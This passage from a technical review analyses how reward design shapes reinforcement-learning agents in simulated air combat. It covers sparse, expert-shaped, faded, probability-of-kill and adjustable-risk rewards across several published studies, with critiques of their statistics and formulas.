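Kurniawan and colleagues trained each method ten times in the 2020 experiments, so their results also show how much scores vary between runs with the same reward. One method was double deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of Q-learning's table of values. After 20,000 episodes, seven of its ten runs scored between 0.62 and 0.92 in the first test, and the other three scored below 0.08.

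Two of these ten runs picked at random would have a 47 per cent chance of coming from different groups. A researcher who trained one agent on each of two rewards could therefore find a very large difference even if the rewards were equally good.

The ranking of two rewards could also depend on how long training lasts. When Kurniawan and colleagues doubled the length of training, the average score in that test fell from 0.59 to 0.41 for double deep Q-learning and from 0.65 to 0.27 for ordinary deep Q-learning.

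How successful a reward looks also depends on which opponent the designers choose. In training, the opponent flew in a straight line at 125 metres a second. In the four tests, it followed paths the agents had not seen. An actor-critic agent that stored its policy in a table averaged 0.88 in the first test and 0.24 in the fourth.

### A sparse reward and an expert's reward

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021). They trained agents with soft actor-critic on the same task under three rewards: a sparse reward, the sparse reward plus terms designed from expert knowledge, and a mixture that gradually changes from the second to the first.

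The simulated aircraft is a 150 kg drone that flies in three dimensions at 80 to 400 metres a second, always at full throttle. The simulator models it as a point with a speed and a direction. The agent controls how quickly the drone changes its bank angle and its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

An agent wins when its opponent is between 200 and 3,000 m away and both the track angle and the adverse angle are below 60 degrees, without having to aim precisely or hit anything. It loses if the opponent reaches the equivalent position against it, or if it breaks a limit on height, speed or acceleration. The sparse reward consists of a bonus for winning, another if the opponent breaks a limit, a penalty for losing, and a fixed penalty for each step until the fight ends. The step penalty is the same wherever the aircraft are, so it encourages the agent to finish quickly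 but gives no guidance on where to fly.

An agent is far more likely to meet this condition by accident than to score a hit in the AlphaDogfight simulator. If the two aircraft are in range and pointing in random directions, the agent meets the condition one time in 16, but has its opponent inside AlphaDogfight's narrow gun cone only about one time in 13,000. An agent that can learn from Zhu and colleagues' sparse reward might therefore learn nothing from AlphaDogfight's.

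The expert reward adds the following at every step:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = \begin{cases} -x^{\mathsf T}Qx & \text{if } d > 3000 \\[4pt] -x^{\mathsf T}Qx - k\left[\left(\dfrac{2d}{3200}-1\right)^2+1\right] & \text{if } d \le 3000\end{cases}$$

The vector $x$ contains the track angle and the adverse angle, each measured in two planes. The first term is the sum of the squared angles, weighted by $Q$, so it penalises large angles much more than small ones. The second term, with weight $k$, applies only within attack range and is smallest at 1,600 m.

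Under this formula, an agent that crosses from just outside 3,000 m to just inside it incurs an extra penalty of $1.77k$ per step, and at 1,600 m the penalty is still $k$. Unless the agent is about to win, it does better to stay out of range. The extra reward is also never positive, so penalties add up over a long fight. With Zhu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, an agent that expects an average penalty of $p$ at every step from now on faces a total discounted penalty of $250p$. If the penalty for losing is smaller than that, the agent does better to lose quickly.

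Zhu and colleagues remove the expert terms during training because they know these terms can mislead an agent. They criticise shaping in general for the same reason, and cite Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper as an example. But that paper proved that potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged. An obvious further test would have been to turn the expert terms into a potential and train a fourth agent on it.

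### Fading out the expert reward

A homotopy is a continuous change from one mathematical object into another. Zhu and colleagues use the idea to connect the two rewards:

$$r_w = r_{\text{sparse}} + w\,r_{\text{extra}}$$

At $w = 1$ the agent trains on the full expert reward, and at $w = 0$ on the sparse reward alone. (The paper's equations and its algorithm count the weight in opposite directions. Here $w$ is the share of the expert terms that remains.) The algorithm works like this:

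1. Start with $w = 1$.
2. Let the agent fly, store its experience, and update the networks with soft actor-critic. After each update, also store the policy gradient, which measures how the update changes the policy.
3. Once there are 10,000 stored gradients, fit a straight line through them. If its slope is smaller than 0.00001 in either direction, treat the policy as settled. Otherwise continue training.
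4. When the policy has settled, lower $w$ by 0.01 and clear the stored gradients. Keep the network as it is, so that the policy for the old reward becomes the first guess for the new one.
5. Repeat until $w$ reaches zero.

The expert terms help the agent reach winning positions early in training, when it would rarely find them by itself. Their influence on what it finally learns then gradually declines. The pace of this decline depends on the agent's progress rather than a fixed schedule, although removing the terms completely takes at least a million updates.

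Some of the expert reward could still affect training after $w$ reaches zero. Soft actor-critic learns from up to a million stored steps, each saved with the reward that applied at the time. If the agent makes one update per step and $w$ falls as fast as the rule allows, the store will still contain steps with nearly the full expert reward when $w$ reaches zero. Designers who copy the method could avoid this by recalculating the stored rewards whenever $w$ changes.

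Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that a path between the two solutions exists and that the algorithm follows it, but the support for the method comes from the experiments. The proof assumes that the solutions form thin curves, technically that a matrix of derivatives has full rank at every solution. Their networks violate this assumption because they consist of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit and halving those leading out does not change the policy, so each solution belongs to a large family of equivalent network settings, not to a thin curve. The equations also hold at local optima, so even a valid path could end at a policy that is better only than its close neighbours.

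### Attacking an aircraft in level flight

In the first experiment, the opponent flew level and did not react. It started 4 to 6 km from the agent and up to 1 km above or below it, with a random heading. Each agent trained for 50,000 episodes. Zhu and colleagues then tested each agent 10,000 times from each of four fixed starting positions. The table shows the share of fights won and the average length of a fight.

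| Starting position | Sparse reward | Expert reward | Faded expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behind the opponent | 100%, 42.1 s | 100%, 37.9 s | 100%, 39.4 s |
| Opponent behind the agent | 6.61%, 44.7 s | 0%, 26.2 s | 98.38%, 35.9 s |
| Head-on | 73.32%, 39.2 s | 7.43%, 31.0 s | 99.94%, 24.7 s |
| Neutral, flying in opposite directions | 100%, 40.1 s | 3.66%, 22.6 s | 100%, 33.2 s |

The agent trained with the faded reward won at least 98.3 per cent of its fights from every start. Averaged over the four starts, the agent trained with the sparse reward won 70 per cent and the one trained with the permanent expert reward won 28 per cent. The expert agent was the fastest of the three when it started behind its opponent and only had to close in, but it almost always failed from the other starts.

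Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expert terms bias the agent away from the real task, and the fight lengths suggest how. With the opponent behind it, the expert agent won no fights, and its fights averaged only 26 seconds. The sparse agent's fights from the same start averaged almost 45 seconds, so the time limit must be at least that long. A large share of the expert agent's fights must therefore have ended early, in a loss. This would make sense if losing quickly brought a smaller total penalty than accumulating angle penalties for a long time, although an agent that simply flew badly could produce the same figures.

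The expert reward might have done better with other weights. A designer who meant to keep it permanently would probably adjust $Q$, $k$ and the penalty for losing until the agent stopped failing, and would probably notice the jump at 3,000 m. The result is therefore good evidence that fading can compensate for flaws in a shaping term, but weaker evidence that permanent shaping is worse than no shaping.

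The 10,000 tests per start also contain less information than a reader might expect, because they all begin from the same position against an opponent that flies the same path. They differ only through random choices in the agent's policy. In all four starts the aircraft are 7.1 km apart, further than in any training fight, so the expert agent may have failed partly because it coped badly with unfamiliar distances. Each column also describes only one trained agent. Kurniawan and colleagues found variation between identical runs, so a difference between single agents needs to be replicated before it can be attributed to the reward.

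### Self-play with the three rewards

In the second experiment, the opponent fought back. Zhu and colleagues trained a new agent on each reward by self-play for 10,000 episodes, with the same policy flying both the blue and the red aircraft. The agents then fought each other 100,000 times for each pairing and allocation of sides. The percentages Zhu and colleagues report exclude draws.

| Pairing | First agent's wins as blue | First agent's wins as red | Draws out of 100,000, as blue and as red |
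|---|---|---|---|
| Faded against sparse | 66.8% | 81.3% | 35,448 and 49,939 |
| Faded against expert | 60.8% | 60.6% | 843 and 619 |
| Expert against sparse | 61.0% | 57.9% | 328 and 372 |

The agent with the faded reward won an average of 67.4 per cent of the decided fights. Of all its fights, including draws, it won 51 per cent, drew 22 per cent and lost 27 per cent. Its lead is still clear but less impressive when draws are included, because more than a third of its fights against the sparse agent had no winner.

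The expert agent beat the sparse agent from both sides, although the same expert terms had done far worse than the sparse reward against an opponent in level flight. Zhu and colleagues still call the expert reward unsuitable for such contests, mainly because its self-play did not settle into a balance between the two sides. Within this paper, whether permanent shaping helped therefore depended on the task, even though the simulator and expert terms were the same.

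Fights that involved the expert agent almost never ended in a draw. A reward that penalises the agent for every step of an unfinished fight would encourage this. A pilot in a real fight may well prefer to break off without a result, which such a reward would discourage.

The agent with the faded reward converged after 4,455 episodes, the sparse agent after 6,675 and the expert agent after 8,250, so the expert terms alone slowed convergence. Zhu and colleagues judged convergence by whether the policy gradients had levelled off, but a policy can settle early and still perform poorly.

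They also argue that the faded reward brought its agent to a Nash equilibrium. When each policy fought itself, red won 54.6 per cent of decided fights with the faded reward, 65.1 per cent with the sparse reward and 69.5 per cent with the expert reward. A result near 50 per cent shows that a policy does about equally well from both sides, but it could be equally weak on both. A stricter test would freeze the policy and train a new opponent to beat it. If the new opponent soon won most fights, the policy was not at an equilibrium. All the opponents in this contest came from the same paper and the same training method, so the results give little evidence of how the winner would do against opponents from elsewhere.

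The experiments also do not show that the gradual path is necessary. Switching from the expert reward to the sparse reward all at once, or lowering $w$ by a fixed amount every thousand episodes, would be simpler than monitoring gradients. The experiments tested neither alternative, so the advantage might come merely from training on the expert reward first and on the true objective last.

### Combining angle and distance

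Designers who keep their shaping terms must decide how to combine them. *An air combat maneuver decision-making approach using coupled reward* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward that couples angle and distance with conventional rewards that give each a fixed weight. The agent with the coupled reward received 6.3 per cent more reward on average in fixed scenarios and 22.8 per cent more in changeable ones.

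The McGrew score illustrates why coupling the distance and angle parts of a reward could help. Suppose an agent is at the ideal distance from its opponent, but the opponent is behind it and aiming at it. The distance part is 1 and the angle part is 0. Adding the two with equal weights gives the agent 0.5, half the maximum reward, even though it is about to be shot, whereas multiplying them gives it 0.

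Average reward does not measure how often an agent wins, and a percentage change in it depends on where the designers set zero. If an agent's average rises from 0.80 to 0.85, it has improved by 6 per cent. If the designers subtract 0.5 from every reward, as Kurniawan and colleagues did, the same improvement is from 0.30 to 0.35, or 17 per cent. When two agents have trained on different rewards, comparing them on either reward favours the agent that trained on it. Comparing wins or damage would be fairer.

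Yang and colleagues also trained their agent in a series of contests against opponents that each had their own style. The agent continued to improve from one round to the next and could, to some extent, handle similar opponents it had not faced before. This makes the agent more useful, but the benefit comes from the choice of opponents, and an agent trained with a fixed-weight reward might also improve in the same contests.

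### When sparse and dense rewards conflict

Designers commonly add dense shaping rewards, which the agent receives at nearly every step, to a sparse reward for the result, and assume that the agent will benefit from both. *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* (2025) presents experiments in which the two conflict and the combination harms the policy. Zhu and colleagues' level-flight experiment agrees with this, since their expert agent received the full sparse reward and still did worse than the agent that received only the sparse reward.

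A difference in scale could cause such a conflict even if both rewards favour the same behaviour. Suppose a win earns a reward of 500 and the dense reward is at most 1 per step. The critic usually learns by reducing the square of its errors. If it wrongly predicts the result of a fight, it can be off by 500, which counts 250,000 times as much as being off by 1. Near the end of a fight, the critic's updates therefore depend almost entirely on the result, and it learns little about small differences in position. Early in the fight, however, a single step of dense reward can outweigh the win, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a win more than 618 steps away is worth less than 1.

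Designers can reduce the reward for winning, but the dense reward may then dominate throughout training, as it does for the pursuer that never shoots. Gradually fading out the dense reward avoids the need for one balance that works for all of training. Another option would be to use a separate critic for each reward, so that each critic could learn on its own scale.

### Demonstrations, easier tasks and better opponents

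Expert demonstrations, like shaping, can bring an inexperienced agent to the situations where it can earn a sparse reward. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) combines imitation with reinforcement learning for a task in which the aircraft has to pursue its target, lock on to it and launch a weapon. Every successful demonstration contains all three stages in the right order, a sequence that an agent acting at random will rarely complete.

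Designers who use demonstrations need recordings of an expert rather than a formula for good flying. An agent that only copies the recordings has little guidance in situations the expert never encountered. Reinforcement learning can fill these gaps, and can also improve on the expert if the designers reduce the weight of imitation over time. If that weight stays high, imitation has the same drawback as a permanent bonus, because the agent keeps earning reward for flying like the expert even where another manoeuvre would win sooner.

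An agent can also learn from its own best flights. In a 2020 method by Kurniawan and colleagues, an actor-critic agent first learns with a coarse table that divides all situations into 14,000 boxes. The method then selects the 5 per cent of episodes with the highest total reward. For each box that occurs in these episodes, it pairs the average situation with the action the agent prefers there, and a neural network is trained to reproduce these pairs. This second stage added about 0.01 per cent to the training time. It raised the average score from 0.88 to 0.92 in the first test and from 0.24 to 0.40 in the fourth, although double deep Q-learning reached 0.48 in the fourth.

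This kind of imitation can make learning more efficient, but it cannot correct a bad reward, because it uses the reward to select the best episodes. If a shaping term gives too much reward for trailing, the network will learn from the episodes with the most trailing.

A curriculum changes the task rather than the reward. DeMay and colleagues preferred a curriculum to shaping when they built their AlphaDogfight agents, but they based this on practical experience, not a controlled comparison. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier example in which Qiming Yang and others trained a deep Q-learning agent for short-range combat in two parts, basic training and confrontation. Fading out a shaping term works much like a curriculum, except that the fight stays the same and the reward becomes harder to earn.

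When both sides learn at once, each faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing, so a tactic that once worked may stop working. Zhu and colleagues describe how Zhuang Wang and others dealt with this in 2020 by alternately freezing one side while the other learned, and by using a league, in which an agent trains against a collection of opponents, to prepare it for varied opponents. This makes training steadier and the agent less vulnerable to unfamiliar tactics. But like any self-play, a league does little for an agent that has just begun to learn, so designers usually need shaping, demonstrations or an easier task to get it started.

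### Learning from kills alone

Some agents have learned without any of these aids. Zhu and colleagues' sparse agent received no information about angles or distances in its reward, yet it won every test fight from two of the four starting conditions and nearly three quarters of the fights from another. However, a very wide range of positions counted as a win, and its opponent did not defend itself.

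*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* reports that Piao and colleagues' agents learned missile combat, a more demanding task, from kill results alone. If that description is right, this is the strongest evidence that air-combat agents do not always need shaping, because such fights are long and a missile takes effect well after its launch. The description is brief and second-hand, and it leaves unclear whether the agents received a reward for each kill or only for the outcome of the whole fight.

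Kills might be easier to learn from in missile combat than in gun combat. A guided missile corrects its own course, so a rough launch can still succeed, whereas a gun has to point almost exactly at its target. Designers can also let the agent choose a manoeuvre or a launch every few seconds instead of moving the controls 50 times a second. An agent that decides once a second makes 300 decisions in a five-minute fight, compared with 15,000 in AlphaDogfight, which leaves far fewer actions that could have led to a kill.

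Even a clear success with sparse rewards would show only that shaping was unnecessary for that task with that amount of computing. If untrained agents achieve a kill in one fight out of 1,000, a team that can simulate a million fights will collect about 1,000 examples even if the agents never improve, while a team that can simulate only 10,000 will collect about ten. Shaping might still have saved the first team most of its simulation time, but testing this would require training a second set of agents with shaping on the same task.

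### From simple models to full flight dynamics

Simple flight models make these experiments practical to run. Ace Zero's aircraft move in two dimensions and turn in steps of 10 degrees, and Zhu and colleagues' drone is a moving point that cannot slow down by throttling back. Neither agent has to keep a realistic aircraft under control, so it learns almost entirely where to fly. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an agent also has to learn what the ailerons, elevator and rudder do, and a shaping term that encourages sharp turns may teach it to lose control before it learns to aim.

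Greco (2026) examined this step in a Polytechnic University of Milan thesis that introduces the Autonomous Combat Environment, a common set of tasks and simulators for comparing algorithms. Greco first used simple models to try out rewards, observations, actions and ways of ending an episode, and to test standard algorithms on intercepting, tracking and pursuing a target. Greco then applied the same software to an F-16 in JSBSim, the flight model that AlphaDogfight used.

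As the simulation became more realistic, the results grew more sensitive to initialisation and to the details of the reward. Differences between runs and small flaws in the reward formula may therefore matter more in a realistic simulator than in one that models the aircraft as a moving point.

Greco wanted to see whether effective behaviour could emerge from "pure reinforcement learning", without strategies predefined by experts. Even the task of reaching a target used a dense reward, along with a bonus of 500 for success and a penalty of 500 for failure, so "pure" here does not mean that the rewards were sparse. Designers still have to choose and weight the reward terms, and a choice that worked on the simple model needs testing again on the realistic one.

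## How reward terms set the risks a policy takes

An attack can end in a win or a loss, while an agent that keeps its distance can usually expect a draw. The reward determines how good the odds must be before attacking becomes the better choice. Suppose that a win earns $W$, a loss costs $L$ and a draw earns nothing, and that the designers add a bonus $b$ for engaging the opponent. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a loss, it earns on average

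$$pW - (1-p)L + b.$$

This is more than the zero for a draw if

$$p > \frac{L-b}{W+L}.$$

| Win $W$ | Loss $L$ | Bonus $b$ | Attacking pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last row resembles the AlphaDogfight score, which is zero if the agent dies or does no damage. An agent that maximised only this score would do no worse by attacking and dying than by not attacking.

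Multiplying all three numbers by the same factor does not change the threshold. A penalty for draws lowers it, as does a bonus for engaging. The formula assumes that the agent can always get a draw by fleeing. If the opponent shoots down 40 per cent of agents that flee, the average reward for fleeing is −0.4, and the threshold in the first row falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

### Learning to avoid the fight

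Untrained agents are usually far below these thresholds. Suppose an agent wins one attack in 20, and receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each attack then earns −0.9 on average, so the agent soon learns to stay away. This is the right choice for an agent that fights so badly, but it leaves the agent little practice. If it attacks only when it explores, in 5 per cent of fights, it wins about one fight in 400.

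Intermediate rewards help by raising the average value of an attack, so the agent keeps attacking, and by distinguishing between attacks that end in a loss. Under a win-or-lose reward, an agent that almost got behind its opponent before dying receives the same −1 as one that flew straight into the opponent's line of fire. If a shaping term rewards good angles, the near miss earns more, and the agent can improve long before it wins.

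But if an agent wins only one attack in 20, the bonus has to be as large as 0.9 to make attacking as good as a draw. If that bonus is permanent, the fully trained agent will still attack when its chance of winning is one in 20.

A potential-based bonus avoids this because later penalties cancel it. Approaching the opponent looks attractive early in training, but once the agent's estimates include those penalties, the win rate above which attacking is worthwhile returns to 50 per cent. If the agent still wins fewer than half its attacks by then, it will go back to avoiding combat.

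Designers can also begin with opponents that are easy to beat. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained their agents first against aircraft that hovered in place, then against aircraft that moved and fired at random, and finally against opponents that deliberately attacked. An agent that skipped the first two stages performed worse. This result is consistent with early losses discouraging attacks, but easy opponents can also help in other ways.

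### Missiles that hit by chance

Even a well-judged attack can fail by chance, which makes it harder for an agent to learn which risks are worth taking. A guided missile may miss because of a malfunction, a decoy or a sharp turn by the target. Its probability of kill is the chance that it destroys the target. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman and colleagues tested whether agents learn better when rewarded with this probability instead of the actual result.

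Two fighters modelled on the F-16, each carrying four medium-range missiles, faced a single aircraft on patrol. They learned by dynamic scripting, which assembles a policy, called a script, from human-written if-then rules. For example, one rule fires a missile if the radar shows an enemy within 80 km, and another turns the aircraft around when a missile approaches. Each rule has a weight that determines how likely it is to enter the next script. After every fight, the algorithm raises or lowers the weights of the rules in the script, depending on the reward.

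The team compared three rewards. The first was simply 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second was a mixture based on expert knowledge, with three quarters of the weight on the result, one eighth on time and one eighth on missiles. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis that reworks the experiment, gives the mixture as

$$r_{\text{win}} = \frac34 + \frac18\left(1-\frac{m}{M-1}\right) + \frac18\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad r_{\text{loss}} = \frac18\cdot\frac{m}{M} + \frac18\cdot\frac{t}{T},$$

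where the pair has fired $m$ of its $M = 8$ missiles and the fight has lasted $t$ of at most $T = 10$ minutes. (The missile term for a win cannot fall below zero.) With four missiles fired in five minutes, a win earns 0.87 and a loss 0.125. A winning pair earns more if it wins quickly with few missiles, and a losing pair earns more if it survives for longer and fires more.

The third reward used the probability of kill. If $P_n$ is this probability for the $n$-th missile to reach its target, the missile earns

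$$r_n = P_n\left(1 - \sum_{m<n} r_m\right).$$

Suppose the first missile has a 0.1 probability of success and the second 0.8. The first earns a reward of 0.1. The second earns $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, the probability that the first fails and the second succeeds. This leaves 0.18 for any later missiles.

Both sides' missiles count towards the same total. If the opponent had fired the second missile, the pair would keep its 0.1 and could earn at most 0.18 more. The pair's total reward is therefore its chance of winning, given the order and quality of everyone's shots. Even without a separate penalty for dying, the pair loses reward if it lets the opponent take a good shot first. To collect these rewards, the team made the missiles harmless during training, so that a fight could continue after a hit.

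Toubman also gives the rule that turns a reward $r$ into a change of weight:

$$\text{change} = \max\big(100\,(r-0.5),\,-25\big).$$

After a lucky or unlucky shot, the two rewards can change a rule's weight in opposite directions. Suppose a rule leads an aircraft to fire from so far away that the missile has only a 10 per cent chance of hitting, and the missile hits. The win-or-lose reward is 1, which raises the rule's weight by 50 points, so the rule will probably enter the next script. The probability-of-kill reward is 0.1, which lowers the weight by 25 points. If a missile with a 90 per cent chance of hitting misses and the pair then loses the fight, the win-or-lose reward lowers the rule's weight by 25 points, while the probability-of-kill reward raises it by at least 40.

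Luck would average out over enough fights, but this can take a long time. An agent needs about 30 attempts at each of two shots to tell with reasonable confidence which one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and which 70 per cent. If the reward is the probability of success itself, the agent needs only one attempt at each.

The 2015 team ran 150 learning episodes for each combination of reward and enemy tactic. Each episode had 100 fights, or 300 against the two tactics that took longest to learn. The table shows how much better the pair performed with the probability-of-kill reward in 2015, and then the final win rates from the 2020 thesis.

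| Enemy tactic | 2015: gain over win-or-lose | 2015: gain over mixture | 2020: win-or-lose | 2020: mixture | 2020: probability of kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols, then attacks | 10.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Fires only from close range | 12.4% | 19.4% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evades missiles | 15.0% | 18.1% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Picks a new tactic after each loss | 11.0% | 15.1% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |

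The probability-of-kill reward was best against every tactic in both versions. In 2015 the pair's win rate against the evading opponent rose from about 30 per cent to over 70 per cent. In 2020 the average win rate was 71.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the win-or-lose reward. The reward produced a better policy, but the pair did not reach its final level significantly sooner.

Toubman's result is stronger evidence than Zhu and colleagues' because it comes from 150 repetitions, while they compared one agent per reward. Judging by the spread Toubman reports, comparing one run per reward would have made the win-or-lose reward look better about a third of the time.

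The mixture did no better than the win-or-lose reward, although it was meant to give the agents more information. Toubman blames the terms for time and missiles, and the weight rule suggests how they did harm. A loss earns at most 0.25 under the mixture, and the rule turns every reward of 0.25 or less into the same change of −25, so grading the losses had no effect on learning. The two rewards differed only for wins, which added between 25 and 50 points under the mixture instead of always 50, and this weakened the signal from winning.

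The weight rule also makes the main result harder to interpret. Suppose the missiles fired in a fight give the pair a 40 per cent chance of winning. Under the win-or-lose reward, the rules in its script gain $0.4 \times 50 - 0.6 \times 25 = 5$ points on average, but under the probability-of-kill reward they lose 10. The break-even chance of winning is one third under the first reward and one half under the second. Part of the improvement may therefore come from requiring better odds before a risk is reinforced, rather than from removing luck.

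The method also depends on knowing the probability of kill. In the 2015 study, this probability fell in a straight line from 1 at launch to 0 after 80 km of flight, and the simulator could calculate it exactly. The team acknowledged that the probability is much more complicated for a real missile.

### Penalties larger than a kill

Selmonaj and colleagues deliberately penalised failure more heavily than they rewarded success. Their fight policy receives between 1 and 2 for a kill, −2 if an opponent destroys its aircraft, −2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and −5 for leaving the combat area. In a simple duel, attacking therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of winning is above a threshold of 50 to 67 per cent, depending on the reward for the kill.

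The boundary penalty is set high so that an agent that kills two opponents and then leaves the area ends with a negative total. If a chase near the boundary is certain to end in a kill worth 1.5 unless the agent leaves the area first, the agent should break off when the chance of leaving exceeds 23 per cent. If the penalty were 2, it should continue until that chance exceeded 43 per cent.

This reward penalises friendly fire relatively lightly. An agent receives 1.5 for a kill and −2 for hitting a friend, so a shot is worth taking if it is less than three quarters as likely to hit the friend as the enemy. Selmonaj and colleagues tried a stricter version in which the friendly aircraft hit also receives −2, which gives agents a reason to stay out of each other's line of fire. The agents shot each other less often, but they also shot down fewer opponents, and more fights ended in draws. The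 researchers concluded that accepting some friendly fire improves combat performance and kept the original reward. A commander who counted friendly losses separately might well have chosen the stricter version.

Rewards for safe behaviour can also backfire. The same researchers trained an escape policy, whose only task is to survive, with penalties alone. In a second version, they added 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 km from the opponents and subtracted 0.1 for every step within 6 km. In a third, the agent also had to be flying faster than 600 knots to earn the bonus and slower than 300 knots to incur the penalty. Agents trained on penalties alone survived longest. Those with the speed condition often flew out of the combat area.

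Agents may leave the training area because it is only 30 km across. An agent that tries to stay 13 km from its opponents will often be near the edge, and at high speed it can easily cross it. This is a likelier reason than the one Selmonaj and colleagues give, which is that an agent can collect so many small bonuses that its total stays positive even if it dies. Their reason is not convincing because the agent keeps the bonuses it has already earned whether or not it dies, and dying loses it all future ones.

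Their commander policy orders each aircraft to attack or escape. It receives the 0.1 bonus for well-timed attacks, which could in theory make prolonging a fight earn more reward than a kill. In this version it also receives 0.1 for ordering an escape when an opponent has the advantage. The researchers trained eight commander designs with and without these bonuses. The bonuses increased the share of attack orders in seven designs and the win rate in six, most of all in the best design, where wins rose from 55.9 to 63.7 per cent. Each win rate comes from 1,000 test fights, so differences of less than about four percentage points could be chance, but all four larger differences favoured the bonuses. Draws became less common in six designs, although a commander that prolonged fights to collect bonuses would probably have drawn more often.

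### Threats and ammunition

Penalties for being under threat make an agent more cautious before anything has gone wrong. Toubman describes a measure that Yao and colleagues used in 2015 to select air-combat policies. It gives 0.7 for a win, a third of that for a draw and nothing for a loss. It adds up to 0.2 for the share of the fight in which no radar or missile is tracking the aircraft, and up to 0.1 for the share of missiles that hit. If only the result counted, and an attack ended in either a win or a loss, attacking would score better on average than a certain draw when the chance of winning exceeded 33 per cent. If enemies would track the attacker for half the fight but never track an agent that stays away, the threshold rises to 48 per cent, ignoring the missile term.

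Toubman objects that a penalty for each agent's own exposure can punish good teamwork, because one aircraft may briefly expose itself so that the other can take a good shot. The penalty discourages this tactic even when it improves the pair's chances.

Rewarding partial damage encourages riskier attacks. In a 2018 gun-combat simulation by Leuenberger and Wiering, an agent gained 5 points for each bullet that hit and lost 25 if the opponent destroyed it. Five hits destroyed an aircraft, so a kill earned 25 points. If failed attacks land no hits, an attack needs a better than 50 per cent chance of success to have a positive expected reward. If they typically land two hits before the agent dies, the agent keeps 10 points and the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent.

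Designers often penalise weapon use too. Jung, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, trained a simulated F-16 with five missiles and five defensive countermeasures per fight. Their reward penalises each missile or countermeasure used, as well as crashing and being shot down. If a kill earns a reward of 1 and firing a missile carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should not fire when the missile's chance of a kill is below 10 per cent.

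An agent that plans ahead already has a reason to save missiles for better shots later in the fight, because its supply is limited. An added penalty for firing makes sense mainly if unused missiles have value afterwards, for example in the next fight. If the penalty is too high, the agent may be shot down with missiles left. Jung and colleagues compare learning methods that share one reward, so their experiments do not show how the penalties changed the agent's behaviour.

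A sign error in such a term can reverse its purpose. Selmonaj and colleagues say that they include the remaining ammunition in the reward for a kill to encourage efficiency. The formula they print adds

$$\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\text{rem}}}{c_{\max}},$$

where $c_{\text{rem}}$ is the ammunition left. This is zero for an agent that has fired nothing else and close to 1 for an agent that has almost run out, so it rewards waste. The agent would hardly delay a kill for this, because with a discount factor of 0.95 each step of waiting costs 5 per cent of the reward. But it would have a reason to fire freely on the way to its target. The formula may simply be a misprint.

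### Risk as a setting

Designers normally fix all these weights before training, so they have to train another agent if they want a more cautious one. Lockheed Martin's team trained separate aggressive and conservative policies for AlphaDogfight. Källström and Heintz instead trained agents whose level of risk-taking a user can adjust after training, in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

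In their simulation, a strike aircraft has to reach a target protected by air defences. An escort with a radar jammer can protect it, but only if the two aircraft line up properly with the target, which takes time. The reward at each step is

$$r = \theta\, r_{\text{time}} + (1-\theta)\, r_{\text{safe}} + r_{\text{target}}.$$

The time term is −1 per second. The safety term penalises the escort for being out of position and rewards good jammer alignment. The third term is the reduction in distance to the target, which has the exact potential-based form that Fu and Yang's distance term lacked, because the discount factor is 1. The mission ends when the strike aircraft comes within 10 km of the target, so all successful missions finish with nearly the same potential, and the term distorts the comparison only for missions that run out of time.

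Before each training episode, the program picks a random $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.8 and includes it in what the agents observe. The agents therefore learn how to fly for any balance in this range, and after training an instructor can simply set the number. Källström and Heintz tested three settings, and a reward closer to zero is better:

| $\theta$ | Safety reward | Time reward |
|---|---|---|
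| 0.2 | −358 | −396 |
| 0.5 | −400 | −350 |
| 0.8 | −485 | −339 |

In one example, the cautious agents lined up before entering the range of the air defences and took 179 seconds, while the fast agents flew in before they had lined up and took 141. Raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.5 gained 47 points of time and lost 41 points of safety, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 gained only 11 points of time and lost 86 of safety. The setting made much less difference with a learning algorithm that trained each agent separately. The safety reward measures position and alignment, and the results do not include how many aircraft the air defences would have shot down.

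The same method would work for the break-even calculation. If designers trained an agent with loss penalties ranging from 0.5 to 3 and gave it the current penalty as an input, a user could set its threshold for attacking anywhere from 33 to 75 per cent.

Controlling how much risk a policy takes is useful in training because the best fighter is not always the best training partner. Källström, Granlund and Heintz (2022), in *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents*, interviewed three experienced pilots and surveyed 25. The pilots wanted simulated opponents that could be adjusted to the trainee and would sometimes make human mistakes. The researchers suggest varying the opponents' skill, aggressiveness and risk-taking. They recommend keeping separate rewards for aims such as good position, staying undetected and saving resources, and combining them with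 a function that expresses each agent's priorities. For very challenging opponents they prefer sparse rewards, because frequent rewards may bias the policy.

Källström and colleagues also found a kind of recklessness in an exercise to intercept intruders. The learning agents turned frequently, while human operators more often flew straight. The reward depended only on distances to the intruders, so it did not penalise hard manoeuvres. The researchers suggest adding such a penalty or letting the agent choose from higher-level actions.

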